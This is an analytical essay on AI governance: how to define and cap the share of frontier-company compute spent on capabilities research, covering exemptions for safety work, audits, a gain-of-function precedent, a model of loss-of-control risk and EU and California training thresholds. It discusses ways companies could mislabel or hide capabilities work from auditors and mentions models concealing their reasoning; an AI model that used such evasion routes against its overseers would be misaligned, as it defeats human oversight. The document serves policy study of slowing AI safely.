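Westover and Sheffield start from the requirement that, under the definition, a substantial limit on compute for capabilities activities should substantially slow AI progress. A list can fail this requirement by leaving out an activity. If it named only pretraining, a company could move its chips to reinforcement learning and keep improving its models.

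The limit must also work when companies change or redescribe their activities to escape it. A team that studies "reasoning" could relabel its work "reliability" without changing any code. Dean and Larsen list the misclassification of capabilities compute among the problems that can arise without explicit deception. For example, a manager who needs chips for a borderline project will naturally emphasise its safety benefits.

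Finally, the definition should be simple enough to apply that reasonable experts largely agree on how it classifies an activity, even if they disagree about how much the activity helps. Two engineers may agree that producing a million computer-written algebra problems is data generation without agreeing on whether the problems would improve a model. This is the main advantage of a list over a pure effect test, which would require them to settle that disagreement first.

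Westover and Sheffield point out that a very simple definition, which counts all work at an AI company as capabilities activities, meets all three requirements. A limit on all work would certainly slow progress. Companies would gain nothing by relabelling their work, because no label would be exempt, and experts would have nothing to disagree about.

They give two reasons for wanting a more complicated rule that exempts some work from the limit. First, companies could use their remaining compute to make AI safer. Second, outside access to the models spreads both power and information about what the models can do. If serving customers counted towards the limit, a company might well drop some of them to make room for research. The public would then know less about the most capable models, and more of the models' use would be inside the company.

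A similar definition appears in *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Dean, Larsen and Lifland work. Its first option for a government is a temporary pause, which could require companies to use all their compute for outside customers and ban every internal use of chips, whatever its purpose. Even this strictest possible list would miss some of what drives progress. Companies could generate training data in advance and store it, and human engineers could keep making inference more efficient, since that takes ingenuity more than chips. However, the AI Futures Project notes that no company could train a frontier model under this rule.

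### What stays outside the limit

Westover and Sheffield exempt two kinds of internal work from their definition, "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If the definition proves too hard to apply, they suggest cutting one or both exemptions, which would bring it closer to the version that counts everything.

Whether a rule can safely exempt product development or safety work depends on how narrow the work is. An app that lets a model read a customer's calendar improves one product, but a training method that makes the model better at planning would also improve every later model and the company's own research agents, so exempting it as product development would defeat the rule's purpose. Similarly, a safety filter for questions about nerve gas does one job, whereas a programme to make a model's reasoning more dependable could include almost any kind of research.

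Dean and Larsen sort all of a company's compute into these categories:

- Serving customers, through apps or through direct connections to the customers' own software. A separate entry covers the part whose output the company later trains on, including output that it paraphrases first.
- Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse.
- Internal inference, which includes evaluations, coding agents and reinforcement learning attempts. The safety part of it is the part without significant side effects on capabilities.
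- Non-capabilities research and development, whose side effects on capabilities are minimal.
- Capabilities research and development, defined as all other research and development.
- Idle chips, such as spares and new machines that nobody has started using.

They also name four activities central to capabilities work: experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable AI systems, and internal inference that supports any of these.

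The phrase "all other" matters more than the four examples. It makes capabilities the default category for research, so a company that invents a new kind of project must show that the project belongs in another category. If a rule listed only the forbidden activities, companies would be free to do anything its drafters had not thought of. The industry changes its methods every few months, so such a rule would probably be useless within a year or two.

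The wording is somewhat inconsistent, however. Dean and Larsen's general rule counts compute with *any* positive effect on capabilities, but they exempt research with a *minimal* effect and inference with no *significant* effect. A project with a small but real effect therefore counts as capabilities work under the general rule and is also exempt under its category. Anyone turning the text into law would have to choose one of the three words. Dean and Larsen say they published quickly because they thought the situation was urgent, and that they are not very confident in any given detail.

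Westover and Sheffield's two principles help with such cases. One is their preference for false positives (harmless work that the rule counts as capabilities) over false negatives. A small calculation shows why exemptions are risky:

effective capabilities share = counted share + e × exempt safety share

Here e is how much an average hour of exempt safety research advances capabilities, as a fraction of what an hour of capabilities research does. In one of its projections, the AI Futures Project assumed that a company uses 5% of its compute for capabilities and 25% for safety, and that the safety work advances capabilities as much as another 5% would. That makes e equal to 0.2, which is enough to double the share of compute that effectively goes to capabilities, from 5% to 10%. If relabelling capabilities work as safety research raised e to 0.5, the effective share would be 17.5%.

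*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which a laboratory divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Among the rules Gan tested that keep these shares constant, committing to one before anyone knows what the safety technology will look like has little downside, unless safety work also advances capabilities.

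The other principle is that an activity's classification hardly matters if the activity uses very little compute. A regulator therefore doesn't have to rule on thousands of minor jobs, but some activities that plainly belong on the list won't be limited in practice.

### Six cases

Running a misuse classifier, such as one that blocks requests for help with weapons, is the easiest case. Dean and Larsen put such classifiers in their own category, separate from capabilities. They also propose that the company record which workload each monitor is checking, so an auditor could check whether the monitor was really in use.

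The classification becomes less clear if the company runs the same classifier over its pretraining text to remove pages about dangerous viruses. Data filtering is on the list of central capabilities activities, presumably because removing bad text makes a better model, but this filtering leaves the model with less knowledge. It has no positive effect on capabilities, so the general rule should exempt it even though the list includes it. If the rule errs toward false positives, the limit would apply to this filtering and discourage one of the few safety measures that directly remove a dangerous ability.

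Building an environment for reinforcement learning counts as capabilities research because it is work on training data. An environment consists of a task, a simulated workspace where the model attempts it, and a program that grades the result. For example, it might contain broken software and a set of tests that a correct repair would pass. But engineers can write an environment with very little computing, in which case the low-compute principle makes the classification irrelevant. This loophole is limited, because the environment does nothing until the company trains a model in it, and that training takes many chips and counts in full. The company could still build up a large stock of environments during a slowdown and use them all when it ended.

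A company could also pay another firm to do the restricted work on that firm's chips. The AI Futures Project describes one version, in which an outside company runs the reinforcement learning attempts, grades them and sends them back. To prevent this, it suggests that frontier companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customer data.

A test for dangerous capabilities may consist of the same files as an environment, as with the hundred AI research tasks described earlier. Writing and running these tasks takes little compute. The hypothetical 200-billion-parameter model from earlier would need about 56 chip-hours to attempt each task ten times, using 200,000 tokens per attempt. Evaluations fall under internal inference in Dean and Larsen's categories, and this one would count as safety work if it had no significant effect on capabilities.

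So the classification depends on what the company does with the results. Dean and Larsen's log records whether the output of an inference job feeds into training, which would reveal whether a company trained its next model on the transcripts. It would be harder to catch a company that ran the test on 40 trial versions of a model and kept the training recipe with the best score. Under the list's wording, that is an experiment to improve algorithms, but the records could look like those of 40 safety evaluations.

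A faster inference kernel is a harder case for the low-compute principle. A kernel is a program that tells a chip how to carry out an operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Suppose a new kernel takes 500 chip-hours to develop and lets each chip produce 10% more tokens. If the company may use a million chip-hours a month on reinforcement learning attempts, the new kernel has the same effect as raising that limit by about 100,000 chip-hours every month.

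The kernel has a positive effect on capabilities, so the general rule covers it, but an engineer who wrote it to cut the cost of serving customers could reasonably call it narrow product development. Whether a compute limit would register the improvement depends on the unit of measurement. Dean and Larsen count chip-hours, which would not register it. A limit on the number of operations would register it if the kernel kept the chip busier, but not if it produced the same tokens with fewer operations. In practice, any rule about compute will probably permit kernels and need a limit that allows for the resulting gains.

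Training for honesty can count as safety or capabilities research, depending on how the company organises the work. A team might take a finished model and train it to admit when it doesn't know something. With 100,000 questions, 16 attempts at each and 2,000 tokens per attempt, generating the answers and training on them would take about 3,600 chip-hours for the invented model, or roughly 0.04% of its pretraining run. This could plausibly count as a narrow safety activity, and it is small enough to ignore anyway. But it might have some effect on capabilities, since a research agent that admits its experiment failed is more useful than one that makes up a result, and under the general rule even that slight effect would count.

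Now suppose the company mixes the same 100,000 questions into the post-training of its next flagship model, along with millions of coding and science tasks. The whole job trains a more capable AI system, and there is no obvious way to separate out the share of training that goes to honesty. Or suppose the team tests new training methods on honesty because it is easy to grade, and expects the best method to work for coding too. Those tests are experiments to improve algorithms. The team's goal is the same in each case, so a regulator would learn little from a project description and would need to see the individual jobs.

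Interpretability research on a frontier model is the hardest of the six to classify. It can use a lot of compute, so the low-compute principle doesn't always remove the problem, and its effect on capabilities may appear years later or never. An official who reads the log a week afterwards can see the code and the stated purpose, but two teams might run the same code for different purposes. The work seems exempt if a team was looking for signs that the model conceals its reasoning, but it was an experiment to improve algorithms if the team was trying to find out why the model loses track of long documents so that someone could fix this.

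A strict preference for false positives would put all interpretability research under the limit, because we know from induction heads that explaining how a model works can lead to a better design. But one of Westover and Sheffield's reasons for having exemptions was to leave companies compute for safety, and Amodei wanted the extra time in large part to study frontier models. A sensible compromise would be to exempt research that explains models but count any later work that uses the explanation to build new ones. Under such a rule, the Stanford group could have learned about induction heads freely, but training new models with its H3 component would have counted as capabilities work from the first run.

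### Checking the labels, or making them unnecessary

Any exemption gives companies a reason to use its label, so someone has to check. Dean and Larsen would have an auditor verify each report, and would have the company publish descriptions of perhaps 30 exempt projects, selected at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a mislabelled project takes up a fraction s of the exempt compute, the chance that it appears in a sample of 30 is

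1 − (1 − s)³⁰

A project that uses 10% of the exempt compute has about a 96% chance of appearing in the sample, while one that uses 1% has only a 26% chance. But Dean and Larsen suggest that a company might report every two weeks, and over a year the small project would almost certainly appear at least once. Random sampling is therefore good at finding large or persistent evasions, but it doesn't help when a project's description sounds like safety research to everyone who reads it.

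The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could tell safety research from capabilities research, because companies know far more about their own research than any official does and most projects are probably a mixture of the two. It therefore proposes replacing the classification with a rule that companies spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and publish the code and results. A company that used this compute to improve its models would bear the full expense but share the benefit with all of its rivals, so it would have little reason to try. An auditor would only have to check that the company had published the work.

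Publication also has drawbacks. Researchers get the most relevant results by experimenting on the company's real models with its real software, but the company won't want to reveal either. The AI Futures Project would therefore let researchers withhold some things, such as code that reveals a model's design, and ask the auditors for more exceptions. The auditors would make sure that any progress on capabilities still became public. The project would start with a share of about 5%, low enough that companies would not do great harm by using all of it for capabilities research, and raise it to perhaps 25% if the arrangement worked.

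The more serious weakness is that publishing removes a company's private advantage but not the progress in capabilities. Stanford's H3 was public from the start, which is how other model designers came to use it. An interpretability result that helps one company a little could help five if they all read it. The proposal's remedy is to adjust the arrangement until it produces safety results without much progress on capabilities. But checking this would require someone to judge how much the published work advanced capabilities, which is close to the judgement that publication was meant to avoid.

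Another approach is to make the list shorter. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggests specifying which automated AI research activities are likely to pose severe risks and setting a threshold for them. Once a company crossed the threshold, policy would encourage it to move resources to other uses, such as serving customers and developing new applications. This would leave most ordinary research unaffected. It would also make the disputed cases matter more, because a company would have more unlisted activities to move to.

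### Restricting ideas as well as computing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took nearly the opposite view of work that uses little compute. In November 2025 it published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft limits the size of training runs and restricts research that advances AI towards superintelligence, including research on better training methods and more efficient algorithms. It also restricts research that would make the treaty harder to verify, such as ways to train a large model on many scattered machines or on ordinary consumer hardware.

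MIRI needs this clause because algorithmic progress would weaken the draft's limits on training runs. At the threefold yearly gain in the earlier example, a training run of a fixed size could achieve after three years what would have taken 27 times as much compute at the start. The draft therefore can't exempt research just because it took only one chip and one day.

The boundary matters much more to individual researchers under MIRI's draft than under Westover and Sheffield's definition. A doctoral student with an idea for a more efficient model design is too small to matter under Westover and Sheffield's definition, but may be doing restricted research under MIRI's. Inspectors can count chips in a data centre, but they would have to detect forbidden research largely by monitoring researchers, for example through interviews and whistleblowers. A list that reaches this far also has to be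 more precise than a compute limit, because a mistaken label could end somebody's career, whereas a mistake under a compute limit would lose a company some chip-hours.

The clause also overlaps with ordinary AI safety work, since a more efficient interpretability tool could count as a more efficient algorithm. Under the draft, a technical body would interpret the restrictions and update them as the field changes. That is probably unavoidable, but it means officials would decide many of the cases under a restriction whose purpose is set by the treaty's text.

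### What happened when the United States paused a kind of research

Governments have tried to write a similar rule for virology. "Gain-of-function" research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. In 2011, two teams reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They hoped to learn which mutations to watch for in nature, but critics feared that such a virus would escape. On 17 October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories that year, the US government announced a funding pause.

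The pause covered projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the respiratory route. The government withheld new funding for such projects and asked researchers with existing public or private funding to stop voluntarily. It exempted tests of naturally occurring viruses, unless researchers could reasonably anticipate that the tests would strengthen the viruses. The head of a funding agency could also exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

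This wording classifies research by its effects, which Ngo found very difficult to do for alignment research, but two differences make it easier to apply. It covers only three groups of viruses and a few dangerous properties, whereas "capabilities" covers everything a model can do. It also relies on what a reasonable expert would expect in advance, so nobody has to wait for the outcome.

Even so, the pause covered more than the research that most worried its drafters. It stopped 21 projects, including some on seasonal flu and vaccines. Several others aimed to develop mice that could catch MERS, for testing treatments. This can involve adapting the virus to mice, and a virus that makes mice sicker has become more harmful in a mammal. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, reviewed the projects individually and let 10 of the 21 resume while the pause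 was still in effect.

The government favored false positives by starting with broad wording and then releasing the projects that seemed useful or harmless. This seems to have worked tolerably well, although some of the scientists lost months of work. But NIH had only 21 projects to consider, while a frontier AI company runs an enormous number of computing jobs. Dean and Larsen expect AI systems to classify some of these jobs and people to classify the rest by hand.

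The phrase "reasonably anticipated" was also open to dispute. In 2016, an institute within NIH had to apply it to experiments planned by EcoHealth Alliance, a US nonprofit that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The experiments would combine parts of different bat coronaviruses. The officials decided that the pause did not cover them, but required the researchers to stop if any of the new viruses grew more than ten times as well as the strain it came from. In 2021, NIH told Congress that mice infected with one of the combined viruses had become sicker than mice infected with the original, and called this result unexpected. Critics argued that the officials should have anticipated it.

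The condition is worth borrowing even if one disagrees with that decision. A regulator could exempt a safety project in advance and require the company to report it if the resulting model improved by more than a set amount on tests of coding or research. The exemption would then depend less on forecasts of whether the project would improve capabilities. The reporting requirement would not help with interpretability research, because the gain comes later and in a different model.

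NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a review framework to replace it. The framework covered research reasonably anticipated to create, transfer or use an enhanced "potential pandemic pathogen", one likely to be highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans. It no longer named particular viruses, and it excluded disease surveillance and vaccine development. In its first five years, the department reviewed only a handful of projects under it. In 2023, a federal advisory board recommended broadening the definition and ending the blanket exclusions.

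The White House published a wider policy in May 2024, which extended coverage from highly virulent pathogens to those likely to cause moderate or severe disease. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement within 120 days and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The order's definition covered any infectious agent or toxin and listed seven kinds of outcome, such as resistance to treatment or the ability to infect new species. NIH told the scientists it funded to search their projects for work that might qualify, and it suspended dozens of projects that summer.

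## Can a slowdown be defined by the share of computing power spent on research?

Labelling computing jobs slows a company down only if someone adds up the labels and limits the total. Dean and Larsen would measure capabilities work as a percentage of all the compute a company uses. Companies would first publish regular, audited reports of what they use their compute for, called verified compute allocation disclosures. They would then lower the percentage that goes to capabilities research and use the freed chips for customers and safety work.

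### From a log of jobs to a published percentage

The disclosure has four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs the log also includes the code and data, the AI agent that started the job (if one did), and any further jobs or agents that the job itself started. For inference it includes the model and the number of tokens, plus a transcript unless the company has agreed to keep no data.
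2. The company converts its different chips into one unit, such as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. It sorts the jobs into the categories described in the previous section and estimates how much of its compute sat idle.
3. It publishes the percentages, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve.
4. An independent auditor verifies the report.

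The links between jobs matter because agents now start many experiments themselves. If an engineer's coding agent launches 50 small training runs, an auditor can use these links to trace them all to one project.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the report where false statements carry penalties. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large developers, and move as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. They think this would also make companies check their figures carefully, because the chief executive and the board would want to be sure they weren't lying.

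Dean and Larsen give an example of a company's report before and after a reallocation. The capabilities share in the last row includes both capabilities research and the customer traffic that the company later trains on.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serving customers, output not used in training | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, output later used in training | 2% | 1% |
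| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| **Capabilities share** | **66%** | **20%** |

Capabilities work loses 46 percentage points of compute, of which 32 go to serving customers, 7 to misuse classifiers and 7 to safety and other exempt research. Safety research gets nearly three times as much compute as before, but most of the freed compute goes to customers. The proposal therefore costs less than it first appears to, provided that customers will pay for that much more inference.

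### How far the published figure can be trusted

According to Lifland, an auditor has to establish both that the monitored compute follows the stated allocation and that the company isn't using any unmonitored compute. Lifland thinks almost any rule for slowing AI needs both checks, even one that never mentions compute, because a company could break it on unmonitored chips.

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company that only publishes its percentages has little to gain from falsifying them, but a company under a cap would have a strong reason to. It might leave some compute out of the log or mislabel capabilities work. Executives could deceive the auditor, or employees could deceive the executives. Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing could keep the error to about 6% even when companies have this incentive.

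An error of that size would matter more under a strict cap than a loose one. If the error is 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities under a 15% cap might be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. For a company that reported 66%, the same error would mean it was using 72%, only about a tenth more than it reported.

Secrecy limits what auditors can publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the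 right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

An audit of compute shares would have some of the same problems. A company could publish the percentages without revealing much, but the evidence behind them includes project descriptions, code and data sets that it would want to keep secret, so competitors would mostly have to trust the auditor.

### How companies divide their compute now

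Dean and Larsen's starting figure of 66% is close to what outsiders have estimated for real companies. The research group Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, which puts research at roughly 74%. The reports were based on documents OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024, so the figures include projections for the last quarter. They also presumably leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Including that spending would lower the research share without any change in OpenAI's research.

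The training runs that produce released models account for a small share of AI companies' spending on research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that share at 9.6% for OpenAI. It was 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest went on experiments, computer-generated training data, models that the companies never released and other research.

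These figures are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, with more idle time and more failed jobs. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one video model. Even so, final runs were a minority of research spending at all three companies.

A cap on the compute used for capabilities would probably reduce experiments more than final training runs. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 66 on capabilities, including about 7 on final training runs. If a cap limited capabilities to 20 units, the company could keep its final runs at full size and cut everything else from 59 units to 13. It would probably do something like this, since the final runs produce the models it sells. With fewer experiments, the search for better algorithms would slow.

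The figures for Anthropic come from two incomplete sources. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate for the week of 13 to 20 July. If research takes around 70% of Anthropic's compute, safety work used about 4% of the total, the same as the exempt research in Dean and Larsen's "before" column. The other source is the registration statement Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public. Gan calculates from it that paying customers accounted for at most 38% of the company's compute spending in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026. The remaining 73% or more in 2026 went to free users and other internal uses as well as research.

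Anthropic does not yet keep the kind of records that a cap would need. According to Gan, the 6% estimate relies on best-effort labels for a single week, and the registration statement describes compute as one pool that the company plans "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its compute allocation, and expects its figures to change if companies coordinate on a slower pace.

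### A smaller share can be a larger amount

A company can cut the share of its compute spent on capabilities research and still do more of that research if its total compute grows. For example, a company might have 100 units of compute and spend 66 of them on capabilities research. A year later it has 200 units and spends 80 of them on capabilities. It could truthfully report a big shift away from capabilities research, from 66% of its compute to 40%, even though the amount spent on that research has risen by about a fifth.

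Without any cap, research fell from about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025, according to the estimates that Gan collects. Over the same period, Epoch AI reports, spending on research compute was projected to grow from about $5 billion to $9 billion. Epoch AI also says that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 total. A 20% cap on that budget would allow $10 billion for capabilities research, more than the 2025 figure for all research compute. A 15% cap would allow $7.5 billion, which is less than in 2025 but more than in 2024. Computing power also grows faster than spending, because newer chips do more computation per dollar.

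When a company caps the share of its compute that goes to capabilities research, the amount returns to its old level sooner if total compute grows faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. If compute grows as fast as spending, a cut from 66% to 20% would be undone in about 10 months at Anthropic's rate and 13 months at OpenAI's. After that, the company would have more compute for capabilities research than before the cut. To hold the amount steady while total compute grows fourfold a year, the company would have to lower a 20% cap to 5% after one year and 1.25% after two.

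Capping research at a fixed share of computing power cuts research compute once but doesn't change its growth rate. In the model presented in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. A fixed cap would set progress back, but growth would eventually return to its old rate unless the cap kept falling or companies bought chips more slowly.

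Limiting the amount of research compute would slow research more directly, but limiting its share has practical advantages. A company can publish the share without revealing how many chips it has, and the same limit can apply to companies of very different sizes. A limit on the share also makes extra research compute expensive. Under a 15% cap, a company that wanted one more unit of compute for capabilities research would have to install almost seven units and find other uses for the rest. But if customers want more inference, the company can pay for much of its research expansion by selling it to them.

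California legislators are considering such a limit. SB 27, a bill introduced in early December 2026, would cap the percentage of compute that the largest developers may use for frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the cap would take effect on 1 April 2027. It would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion, including staff pay, on frontier research over the previous 12 months and had trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The hypothetical 200-billion-parameter model described earlier would be just over that compute threshold. The bill would also make companies wait before using new models for their own research, which is a different kind of limit.

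### How much time would a 15% cap buy?

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the sharp acceleration that recursive self-improvement could cause, by a year. Any such estimate depends on how fast compute grows and how strongly research responds to it. Gan's model has explicit assumptions about both, so it allows a rough check:

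pace of progress = φ × (x × K)^ε

Here φ is how productive research is with the models available at the time, x is the share of compute that goes to capabilities research, and K is the company's total compute. The exponent ε measures how strongly research responds to compute. Gan sets ε at ½ and assumes K doubles every six months. Halving the research share then cuts the pace to about 71% of what it was, because researchers drop their least useful experiments first.

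Gan applies this to a stretch of progress that would take 18 months at full speed. Halving the research share adds only 4.1 months, compared with 7.5 months if total compute did not grow. The delay is shorter with growth because the slowed company has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

The same equation can be applied to Dean and Larsen's numbers. If the cap reduces the share from 66% to 15%, the 18 months become about 27, a delay of nine months. If research responded in proportion to compute (ε = 1), the delay would be about 12 months. With ε at ½ and no growth in total compute, the delay would be about 20 months. An estimate of one year therefore seems reasonable, though it is sensitive to quantities that nobody knows precisely.

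The equation also puts an upper limit on the delay from any fixed share:

longest delay in years = log(old share ÷ new share) ÷ log(yearly growth factor of total compute)

If a cap cuts research from 66% to 15% of a company's compute while its total compute grows fourfold a year, the maximum delay is about 13 months. By then, total compute has grown by the same factor as the research share shrank, so the company has as much research compute as it did just before the cap. Its research compute then grows as it would have without the cap, but about 13 months later. Keeping the cap in place for longer doesn't increase the delay. If total compute grows threefold a year, the maximum delay is 16 months.

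This calculation assumes that the cap doesn't change how many chips the company buys. Gan defends the assumption by noting that companies buy compute well before they use it, and that one frontier company gets most of its compute under multi-year commitments. Over a longer period, the assumption could be wrong. A company that gave customers more than twice as much compute might earn more and buy more chips, or it might have to lower its prices so far that building more data centres would no longer be profitable.

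Dean and Larsen themselves think a year is probably not enough to prevent AI systems from taking over. They want governments to use it to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement. The stock of chips would keep growing during that year. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* similarly objects that a large stock built up during a pause would speed up an intelligence explosion if the agreement broke down.

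### Who gives up the compute?

Dean and Larsen describe moving compute away from capabilities research, with most of it going to customers. In Gan's main example, compute moves from customers to safety research, and capabilities research keeps its share. Both reallocate compute, but only the first is a slowdown.

Gan imagines a company that puts 50% of its compute into capabilities research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. In 18 months it goes from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. Without further safety measures, the probability that people lose control of AI along the way is 75%. Gan assumes that safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later danger. Half of this knowledge needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute spent on safety, so doubling that share produces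 only about a fifth more knowledge in total.

A regulator then decides how much service customers should lose. In the main comparisons, they lose 11.5% of the value they would otherwise get during the 18 months. If the regulator keeps the shares constant, this loss allows a safety share of 14.8% instead of 5% and leaves customers with 35.2%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 58%.

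It falls further, to 51%, if the company does most of the safety research early. The company starts by spending more than a third of its compute on safety and returns to 5% about halfway through the gain in capability. What it learns early protects against nearly all of the later danger, and customers lose less because the company has fewer chips and weaker models at that stage. The share spent on capabilities stays at 50% throughout, so every new level of capability arrives on its original date.

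The percentages come from assumptions rather than forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%. Gan therefore assumed that safety research works fairly well. If the initial risk is 25%, the early-safety policy reduces it to 14% in the model.

Gan concludes that compute for extra safety work should sometimes come from capabilities research instead of customers. Slowing capabilities research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also delays better models for customers. Which source is better depends partly on how much compute customers could use once capabilities research no longer needs it, and on how large the research share is to begin with, since taking one percentage point from a very large share causes little delay. At the 11.5% budget,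 capabilities research becomes the better source in every case once its share passes 64%. According to Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending is for something other than serving paying customers, so on those figures Gan would take the compute from capabilities research. This conclusion is tentative because the 73% includes compute for free users.

Gan also used the model to estimate what a regulator loses by fixing the shares before anyone knows how safety research will turn out. Gan tested 13 versions of the future. In some of them, safety research is much less productive, or what researchers learn from one model applies only partly to stronger ones. The regulator has to choose one set of constant shares that stays within its limits in all 13. Gan compared the result with that of a regulator who knows which version is true. In the ten versions where safety work doesn't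 advance capabilities, fixing the shares early raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points. In the other three, where it does, the increase reaches 5.9 points even at the 11.5% budget.

In those three versions, an hour of compute spent on safety advances capabilities as much as a fifth of an hour spent on capabilities research, the same ratio as in the AI Futures Project's projection. With the shares set by the chosen policy, this effect raises the probability of catastrophe only from 58.0% to 58.7%. Most of the loss comes from not moving more compute into safety. Safety work that also improves the models brings customers better service sooner, so a regulator who knew about the effect could have moved even more compute into safety without leaving customers worse off overall than the chosen policy does.

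Whether safety research advances capabilities is the hardest fact for a regulator to learn. Nobody could have told from a log of chip-hours how much RLHF or the study of induction heads would improve later models. Gan assumes that the regulator can see and enforce the split between safety and capabilities research, but the loss still appears because a correctly labelled safety job can improve the next model. In the main case at the 11.5% budget, knowing whether safety research advances capabilities would reduce the worst loss from 5.9 points to zero, while knowing whether it is unproductive would leave the loss unchanged.

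The same uncertainty affects a cap meant to slow progress. In Dean and Larsen's "after" example, 11% of compute goes to exempt research. If an hour of that work advances capabilities a fifth as much as an hour of capabilities research, the effective capabilities share is about 22% instead of 20%, a small difference. If it advances them half as much, the effective share is 25.5%, and every further chip the company moves into safety research slows progress only half as much as you would calculate from the published figures.

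## Can a slowdown be defined by the size of training runs?

A cap on compute shares works only if someone correctly sorts a company's computing jobs by purpose. A limit on the size of training runs needs much less sorting, because it depends on how many operations a run uses, not on its purpose. Richard Ngo raises the awkward case of a frontier model that researchers train to study alignment. This case is easy to decide under a size limit, because all that matters is whether the run exceeds the limit.

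A developer can also work out the number before training begins. By the 6 × N × D formula from earlier, a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes

6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is just under the line of 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act. An inspector who doesn't know the number of parameters can reach the same figure from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. With 20,000 chips of the kind described earlier, this run would take about 13 days.

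### The lines in force and the lines on paper

Under the AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

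The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count as training compute the FLOP used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating private training data, including discarded samples. A developer estimates the total before the main pretraining run and notifies the Commission within two weeks if it expects to exceed the threshold. The estimate may be off by 30%, so a developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used between 6.3 × 10²⁴ and 11.7 × 10²⁴.

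Later training adds to a model's total compute. Suppose the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model gives it a reinforcement learning run of 1.28 trillion tokens, the same length as in the earlier example. Generating the attempts and training on all of them would add about 10²⁴ FLOP, bringing the model's total to just over 10²⁵.

The EU's rules are looser for a company that modifies somebody else's model. *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that such a company normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the company can't find out that figure and the original is a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. The more compute the original took to train, the more a company can add without becoming the model's provider.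 It could add almost 10²⁵ FLOP of training to a model that originally took 3 × 10²⁵, though about the same amount used to train a new model would bring that model to the EU's 10²⁵ threshold.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Most of the duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

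Neither law forbids a training run of any size. A company that crosses either threshold must do more paperwork and testing, but it can still build its next model as fast as it likes. Thresholds that would stop training exist only in proposals, such as MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). No government has adopted the treaty, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist yet.

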